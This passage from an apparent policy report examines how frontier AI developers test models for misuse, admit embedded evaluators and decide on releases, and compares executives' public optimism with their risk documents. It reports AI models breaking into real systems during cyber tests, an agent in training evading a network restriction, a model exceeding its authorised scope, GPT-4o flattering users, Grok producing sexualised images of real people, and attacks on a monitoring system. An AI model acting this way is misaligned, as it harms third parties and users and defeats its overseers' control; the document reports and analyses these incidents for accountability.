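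Developers have reasonable grounds for some of these limits. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and correct factual errors. A published jailbreak could help criminals, and details of training could help competitors. Testers sometimes want secrecy too. OpenAI said that CAISI and AISI prefer to keep some findings private, and METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality in its own work, from public information to information that only certain staff can see. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that the same fact can be both valuable intellectual property and important to judging a model's risks (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

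Critical findings do get published. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and badly framed to be much evidence of the overall risk. METR has also said that OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5 report didn't change the report's conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the removals it notes. Readers can't check what a company removed, but such a statement at least tells them whether the evaluator thought it mattered.

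### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, some cyber evaluations affected organisations that had not agreed to take part. The best-known case is OpenAI's July test, in which models broke into a Hugging Face database. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had also found models acting beyond the intended limits of a test. It attributed these incidents to the test setup combined with the models' growing abilities.

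Anthropic reported on 30 July that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. It stopped external cyber testing, then resumed it with new controls that it described on 31 August, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026).

These cases affect how outsiders can test for misuse, although none involved a customer misusing a model. Capability tests often use a version with weaker safeguards, so a small evaluator may have to contain a system more dangerous than anything its developer sells. Stricter controls make sense, but they may leave testers with less time and a less realistic environment.

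The investigation at OpenAI also showed how little outsiders can do in a short visit. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, had two days on site at first and six days in total after later visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

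### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. These evaluators could follow a model through training, read internal records and ask staff to explain their decisions, whereas an ordinary tester sees a nearly finished model for a few weeks.

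Both companies then had to negotiate the terms. Ten days after the pledges, OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessment and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Computer security researchers often accept a similar delay so that criminals can't use a flaw before it is fixed. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic had since become more flexible.

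The companies and evaluators have announced these arrangements:

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Six people with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk staff; can publish without approval |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
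| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with more limited access; Anthropic pays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Agreed access to records and versions from that run |
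| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; can't publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

#### Anthropic's arrangements

Six METR employees have office space at Anthropic, company hardware and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in a few narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

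Faculty is less clearly independent. Clubic reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Yet Anthropic pays for Faculty's work, and Faculty belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, which has had a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The fees may hardly matter to a company as large as Accenture, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

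#### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the task, the assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. The company linked the programme to the White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

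The programme falls well short of what Altman promised. As NPR reported in November, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

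OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its publications, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes. But an employee who reveals something embarrassing may have to rely on OpenAI to confirm it, although Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses.

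Employees may be reluctant to speak anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

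On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. On 20 October and 5 November, METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

Very little of the embedded work concerns misuse by customers. All four assessors at OpenAI are studying how models behave during training or internal use, or how well the company tests and monitors that behaviour. At Anthropic, SecureBio is reviewing the analysis of chemical and biological weapons, and Faculty's adversarial testing may cover other kinds of misuse. No embedded evaluator has announced plans to examine fraud, stalking or sexual imagery, or to test each new product before launch.

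## How findings affect the decision to release

Other people decide what to do about the problems testers find. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision on a release and can reject the advice of the company's safety committee. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published less about who could stop a launch. In the best-known recent cases, OpenAI launched one model despite testers' doubts and held another back, while xAI has not shown that it tested Grok's image editor for misuse at all.

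### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

Suppose testers find that a new model is much better than its predecessor at working out why a virology experiment failed. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI records the result in a Capabilities Report, along with the other automated test scores and anything that affects how to interpret them. OpenAI sends the report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of safety leaders from different parts of the company. SAG can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs deeper tests first.

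If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways someone could cause severe harm with the model, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. SAG then recommends a release, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so SAG should not ask for a delay if a better filter would solve the problem.

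SAG only advises the company's leaders, who can accept the remaining risk themselves. They can also decide without SAG's participation, so SAG can't block a launch by prolonging its review. The leaders choose SAG's chair, who makes the final decisions within the group, and appoint its members for one-year terms. A member who opposed a launch would need the same leaders' approval to serve another term.

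The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse those decisions, but the framework doesn't require it to approve a launch in advance. The board could have a chatbot withdrawn the day after its launch, but it couldn't recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

OpenAI documents SAG's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary. For major releases, the company promises to publish its own reasons for going ahead but not SAG's recommendation, so outsiders can't count how often its leaders have rejected one. Transluce, one of the four outside assessors now working with OpenAI, plans to study in 2027 how the company uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for public release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan*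 (2026).

A finding about stalking would probably never reach SAG, because the two reports cover only extreme harm. Somebody closer to the product would have to decide whether the problem justified delaying the release.

### The stage reviews of November 2026

In a November 2026 post, OpenAI describes safety reviews that take place before employees start using a model in their ordinary work and again before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the evidence OpenAI wants at each point.

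| Review | What changes afterwards | Evidence and safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| Before use by employees | The model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its infrastructure | Tests of whether the model evades security limits and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour; replays of past coding work; the same filters for cyber and biological misuse as in the public version |
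| Before public release | Many more people can use the model, including some who intend harm | Further safety tests; automated attacks on the newest models; a system card; outside tests of the most capable models; a check of warnings from internal use |

Employees get the same misuse filters as customers will, so OpenAI can find out before launch how often the filters block legitimate work. But internal use is a poor test of misuse, because employees will use the model for tasks such as fixing code and summarising messages, and few will try to use it for crimes such as romance scams.

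SAG doesn't have to look at these reviews, so a model could presumably be used internally without SAG examining it. The 2025 framework still gives SAG a role before a public release that the framework covers.

An incident in September suggests that OpenAI's staff don't always act as quickly as its rules require. In August, OpenAI said staff should pause suspicious activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The rule covered training in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two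 and a half hours to stop the work. If the rule applied to that run, they took about five times as long as it allowed.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central control that can halt a research model's output more quickly, within 35 seconds of an order, but someone still has to decide to give the order.

### Who could stop a release at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

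Under the policy Anthropic followed until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had done enough to deploy a model. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. As at OpenAI, executives made the decision and the board oversaw it, but Anthropic gave one designated officer a share in the decision.

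Since April, the trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it approves the company's choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. None of these powers lets the trust veto a launch. If it learned that a model was too risky, it would still have to persuade the executives or the board to act, though its role in choosing directors gives it some influence.

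Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required a "corporate governance body" to approve the safety case for a model that had reached a dangerous capability level before its general release. It named several councils that might review the company's response to such a model. This is more specific than a promise of senior review, but it didn't resolve the Future of Life Institute's doubt about who could overrule the executives.

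Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI found a similar gap when they built a model of a typical developer from the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), they found a named role that could approve an AI model's temporary use before an audit had finished, but none that could withdraw it. They studied AI agents that write code inside the companies, so their findings don't describe every product launch. Someone may also hold that power without it appearing in the public documents.

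METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the elements that companies' policies share. If a policy includes such a condition but doesn't specify who must act on it, every manager can assume that another one will.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and comparatively weak protections. The company's reasoning is that such a release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it says that it would first have to confirm rigorously that the situation had changed. It would also have to meet these conditions:

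- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because attackers can use more than one model. Suppose a rival's safeguards fail against 40% of determined attackers and OpenAI's fail against 5%. If the outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries both models has a 43% chance of getting help from at least one (1 − 0.6 × 0.95). If OpenAI then relaxed its safeguards so that they failed against 30%, it would still be stricter than its rival, but the attacker's chance would rise to 58% (1 − 0.6 × 0.7). These figures are invented, but they show why being a little better than the worst competitor isn't enough. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced such an adjustment.

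Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, but let it consider lower safeguards if a careless rival had already created a serious risk. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors kept going.

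Although Anthropic dropped the pledge, it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. It used some of that freedom the same spring, when it held back Claude Mythos Preview.

The two companies' argument has some merit. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the public may end up using less safe models, and the careful developer may lose the money and influence it could have used to improve matters. But several developers can make the same argument at once, each pointing to the others. Outsiders also can't easily check who has a significant lead, since companies keep their best models private for weeks or months. OpenAI's version is easier to hold the company to, because it would have to announce the change and explain how its safeguards were still better than the rival's.

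### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. The users didn't set out to harm anyone, so this wasn't misuse, but OpenAI's own review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives an unusually candid account of how a company can override its testers.

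Before the launch, the new version did well in automated tests, and the small share of users OpenAI had given it to seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They hadn't specifically identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. OpenAI weighed the favourable results against this vague concern and decided to launch, which it later wrote was the wrong call.

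The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them well and the user tests looked good.

That promise would also be valuable if OpenAI applied it to common misuse. A counsellor who tries Wren for an afternoon may be sure that it would help the men her clients are hiding from, even if she can't give a failure rate. User ratings wouldn't support her finding, because a stalker who used Wren to find an address would be satisfied with it.

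OpenAI's review doesn't name the people who approved the launch. It is still much better evidence than a press report based on unnamed employees, since the company had little reason to invent a mistake that made it look bad.

### Grok's image tools

In late December 2025, xAI's social network X let people edit pictures posted there by instructing the company's chatbot, Grok. Users soon asked it to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children.

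xAI had good reason to expect this. In August 2025, The Verge had reported that Grok's video tool produced a topless video of Taylor Swift although the reporter hadn't asked for nudity. The company's own usage policy already banned pornographic images of real people. By December, then, xAI had a written rule against the harm and a public example, four months old, of its tools causing it.

There is no good public evidence of what testing preceded the launch of xAI's editing feature. xAI doesn't appear to have published a misuse test of the feature, and its published scores for Grok 4.1 are for the language model. Staff may still have tested the feature. If they did, either the tests missed a problem that a colleague could have found in minutes with one photograph, or somebody knew about the problem and launched the feature anyway.

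CNN's reporting slightly supports the second explanation. An unnamed source told CNN that Elon Musk had objected to restrictions on the image tool at a meeting some weeks earlier, and CNN reported that three members of xAI's safety staff left around that time. Even if the source is right, an objection to restrictions in general doesn't show that Musk or anyone else had seen a test result about undressing people.

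After the images spread, X first limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. In mid-January, after regulators in several countries had begun investigations, X said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The company could have blocked these edits before launch, since doing so didn't require information from real users.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

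OpenAI was more cautious with the two Astra models, but also somewhat flexible about its own rules. On 7 August 2026, it concluded that it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company's 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

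OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and continued some training and evaluations that did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This is compatible with the framework because OpenAI hadn't yet classified the model as Critical. But a company can influence when its strictest rules begin to apply by deciding when the evidence is strong enough.

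Later that month, OpenAI said it was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and described the safeguards this required. It began a limited rollout two days later. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the updated framework before the rollout, so the public had to judge the launch by a separate post from the same week.

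OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In a November 2026 post, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The people who ran those tests and whoever cancelled the launch therefore knew of the problem before the planned release. OpenAI hasn't said whether SAG recommended the decision, whether the executives needed persuading or how often the model overstepped its limits. Other events may also have made the decision easier. When the news came out, OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because of the incident on 20 September, so an October launch would have been difficult anyway.

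This is still the clearest public example of an internal finding stopping a release at OpenAI, but the finding concerned what the model did on its own. The company has not described cancelling a launch because testers found the product too useful to fraudsters or stalkers. Such problems may be easier to fix by adding a filter or removing a feature, as Anthropic did when its testers found that the computer-use tool could help spammers.

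### How long the tests take

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, after allowing months in the past. Some people had less than a week to test its upcoming o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the article, OpenAI published the revised Preparedness Framework, which gave the same reasoning in more detail. OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Experts would do slower examinations from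 time to time to check that the automated tests measured the right things.

Automation and extra staff can shorten some tests. A computer can run 10,000 known jailbreaks overnight, and a company can hire ten testers for one week instead of five for two. These measures help less when each step depends on the one before. Testers can't try to get around a fix until engineers have made it, and a person who has used a model for two months will try things that didn't occur to them in the first week.

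Companies can also start earlier. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers do risk management work before the final training run to make it less of a burden. In the ten-week plan for Wren, the analyst spends the first three weeks writing threat models. If the analyst had written them before the product was ready for testing, the remaining work would have taken seven weeks, and the company could have launched earlier without dropping the second round of attacks.

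Later evidence suggests OpenAI became more willing to delay its work after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Help Net Security reports that the new standards caused significant costs and delays in research, and that monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the models it covered by about 20%. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Glaese, the executive in charge of research and safety, as saying that teams can't proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements.

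These delays gave OpenAI time to secure its training systems, but they don't show that anyone had more days to look for misuse. The dates for GPT-6 Astra are better evidence of testing time. OpenAI announced its preliminary finding on 7 August and its final one on 1 September, and says it ran additional evaluations in between. Its assessment of the model's hacking ability therefore lasted at least 25 days, considerably longer than the testing times in the 2025 article. The comparison is rough because those times included outsiders testing other risks, and a model suspected of being Critical would get more attention.

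The 2026 survey covers outside testers' access, but there is no comparable figure for staff. Developers could easily settle the question by printing in each system card the dates when testing of the final version began, when it ended and when the company decided to launch.

### What an internal audit could check

Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that developers should employ internal auditors, as large companies commonly do. These auditors check whether a company's risk management works and report to the board, not to the executives whose decisions they examine. Schuett thinks they could give the board a more accurate view of the risks and give employees a place to take their concerns.

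At OpenAI, a team reporting to the Safety and Security Committee could examine what happened to the results of misuse tests. It wouldn't repeat the tests themselves.

| Question about a launch | How an auditor could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the decision-makers see all the relevant results? | Compare the test records with the Capabilities Report | Whether staff ran the right tests |
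| Did the company release the version it had tested? | Compare the records of the two versions | Whether a small late change mattered |
| Did the repairs work? | Look for results from new attacks made after the repair | Whether someone will find another way in |
| Did the leaders follow SAG's advice? | Read the recommendation and the final decision | Whether the risk they accepted was reasonable |
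| Did staff follow the rule on suspicious activity? | Compare the time of the alert with the time of the pause | Whether 30 minutes is the right limit |

Auditors could also check whether companies exempt too many small changes from full testing. Suppose Wren's maker ships 100 changes a year that it classifies as small, and ten of them should have had a full assessment. An auditor who examined 20 of the 100 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. That would take much less work than retesting every change.

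In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its compliance with its first scaling policy. The company had finished one round of evaluations three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so the results may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic judged the risk low in every case. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

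The new interval may well have been sensible, but the company that missed the deadline also judged how much that mattered and set the later one, which is a weakness of self-review. An auditor who reported to the board could have told the directors whether staff needed more time or better planning.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audits would slow work down, that executives could gain influence over the auditors, and that the benefits depend on how well the auditors spot poor practices. Few people know both auditing and AI evaluation well. A developer could also respond to the audits by tidying its paperwork without making better decisions.

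An internal auditor, like the outside auditors that Illinois will require, could easily miss a harm that the company's rules don't mention. A good auditor might still notice that Wren reads private accounts and that nobody had asked what a customer could do with them. The auditor could report this to the board, but only the board or the executives could delay the launch.

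## Public optimism and documented risk analysis compared

The executives who can approve a risky launch also tell the public what to expect from AI, and some of them are far more hopeful in public than their companies' risk documents are. Hope about benefits is compatible with a threat model, because the same product can be beneficial and open to misuse. Readers need a checkable definition of a contradiction to judge whether a public statement conflicts with a risk document.

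### What counts as a gap

There is a gap if a leader denies or leaves out a risk named in the company's own documents, or mentions a risk for which the company has published no analysis.

The chief executive of Wren's maker can say that the browser assistant will reunite old school friends in the same week that her staff write a threat model about stalking, and both can be right. If she says that nobody can use Wren to find a person in hiding, she contradicts her staff. If she warns a parliamentary committee that browser assistants will soon help terrorists, but her company has published nothing on terrorism, the committee has no way to judge her warning.

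Omission is much weaker evidence than denial, because every short text leaves something out. Counting an omission is fair only when a leader sets out to describe what AI will do to the world, not when they are just announcing a new app. To count as analysis, a company document needs more than a passing mention of a risk. The company should at least have explained who could cause the harm and how, or published test results and said what they mean.

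This definition misses some companies, because a company passes if its leader never mentions danger and its staff publish nothing. Mistral nearly fits that description. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of the most advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them, but the company has published no safety framework that their statements could contradict.

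### Four statements beside the companies' documents

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* appeared in June 2025, two months after OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025, the same year as the company's safety framework. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* followed in January 2026, eight months after Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 safeguards. Elon Musk's statement for xAI is much shorter. He replied "Dario is right" to a later Amodei essay in September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

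| Statement | Benefits claimed | Misuse acknowledged | Analysis the company had published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Faster science, higher productivity, abundant intelligence and energy | None specific | Thresholds for biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | A personal superintelligence that helps each user reach their own goals | None specific | Scenarios for catastrophic misuse, such as the takeover of a corporate network |
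| Amodei, January 2026 | Advances in medicine, the economy and peace, mostly by reference to an earlier essay | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, seizure of power | A threat model, jailbreak tests and a planning trial for biological weapons |
| Musk, September 2026 | None | None specific | Test scores for Grok without risk levels |

#### Altman

Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, wants researchers to make sure that AI does what people really want, and warns against letting one company or country control superintelligence. But his essay doesn't discuss people deliberately using AI to hurt others. He comes closest when he writes that users should have a lot of freedom "within broad bounds society has to decide on". He doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, although OpenAI was already tracking both under its framework.

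The clearest mismatch concerns AI that helps build better AI. OpenAI's framework treats this as a capability that could lead to severe harm. Altman calls the current use of AI in research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and writes that it could fit a decade's research into a year or even a month. He doesn't mention that his staff had listed this capability as a danger.

#### Zuckerberg

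Zuckerberg spends two sentences on risk. He expects "novel safety concerns" and promises to be rigorous about them, but doesn't say what they are. Meta's staff had been much more specific in the scenarios they wrote for the company's framework.

Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish fewer of its models.

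He also looks forward to glasses that see and hear what their wearer does all day. A man could use such glasses to stalk his former partner, and a framework written for catastrophes doesn't help anyone judge that risk.

#### Amodei

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, but Amodei's account of misuse is unusually detailed for one written by a chief executive.

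Amodei argues that people who could release a plague rarely want to, since they probably have a doctorate in molecular biology, a stable personality and a career to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill. If a model could guide the loner through the work over weeks or months, that lack of skill would no longer be an obstacle. Amodei thinks the best objection is that most such people wouldn't have the patience, but he considers this "very flimsy protection" because it only has to fail once.

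Amodei supports his warning about biological risk with company evidence. He writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, and that the company responded with its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic has also published an analysis of this risk.

Amodei qualified the doubling figure with "may" and "perhaps", but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that twice as many beginners would produce a virus. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, published a month after the essay, found no benefit for novices from models of that period, though it was too small to rule out a doubling.

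Other parts of the essay go beyond what Anthropic had analysed in public. Amodei thinks people should probably worry even more about governments or other powerful groups using AI to seize or keep power, for instance with swarms of autonomous drones. The ASL-3 report doesn't cover this, but Anthropic has since covered part of the problem by publishing cases of state surveillance and tests with fictional political campaigns.

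He also warns about mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that natural enzymes might not be able to break down. The missing analysis is easier to excuse here, because he says that only a model far beyond today's could help someone create mirror life, so his staff could not yet test for that danger.

#### Musk

Musk raised no risk of his own in his three-word comment. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also made the more useful point that research was unlikely to slow down but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

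xAI has published little that would help outsiders see how it might do so. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a decision about release. If Musk thinks companies should hold back dangerous capabilities, readers still don't know how xAI would decide which ones are dangerous.

### How the AI Safety Index graded the companies

None of the four leaders denied a risk outright, and four texts are a small sample. For the broader Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies against absolute standards, each in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

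| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

Every company except Meta scored higher on information sharing than on risk assessment. The information-sharing score gives credit for steps such as signing voluntary codes and publicly acknowledging extreme risks. The risk-assessment score covers the tests a company has run on its flagship model, including tests by outsiders. The comparison is rough because different experts may have graded the two domains, but it is consistent with the idea that companies find it easier to talk about risk than to measure it.

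The institute also concluded that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior". It found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI conflicted with the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This gap differs from the one defined above. A company could publish an excellent threat model, describe it accurately to the public and still lobby against a law that would require one. The institute would count that as a mismatch, but comparing the company's essays with its risk documents would not reveal it.

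#### Limits of the index

Because the institute relies mainly on public evidence, a low grade can reflect poor disclosure as well as poor testing. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and xAI, for the first time, did not.

The reviewers could also weight the indicators however they liked. One might care most about trials with human volunteers and another about rewards for people who report flaws, so the same evidence could earn different grades. Readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C+ could mean that every reviewer gave a C+, but an A-, a C and a D+ average out to nearly the same grade.

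The institute also has policy views. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. One of the index's indicators records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company can reject that policy and still test its products well. But the indicator falls under information sharing, so it doesn't affect the grades for risk assessment.

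### The September 2026 calls to slow down

The index's evidence ends three months before the industry's best-known public warning. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable.

He opens with the benefits of AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He then lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption, with a link to an Anthropic document on each. The document on misuse was Anthropic's latest threat report, published two days earlier, on Thursday, according to The National. Of the statements compared here, his connects public claims to company analysis most directly.

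Misuse plays a small part in his argument, though. He argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up AI development and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents that timeline as his own worry, not as a test result.

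Altman replied the same weekend. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", he wrote, adding that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing, but only if other well-resourced companies in several countries stopped too. In September they went a little further, and each promised to admit independent evaluators whatever its rivals did. Neither promised to slow down alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) identifies this as the main weakness of Amodei's plan.

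According to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November on how its pretraining had improved over time and suggested that the industry use such figures to measure its pace. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. He also said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

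A slower pace could give testers more time to look for misuse, but it would do little about the criminals in Anthropic's threat report, who were using models already on sale.

### Optimism as a sales pitch

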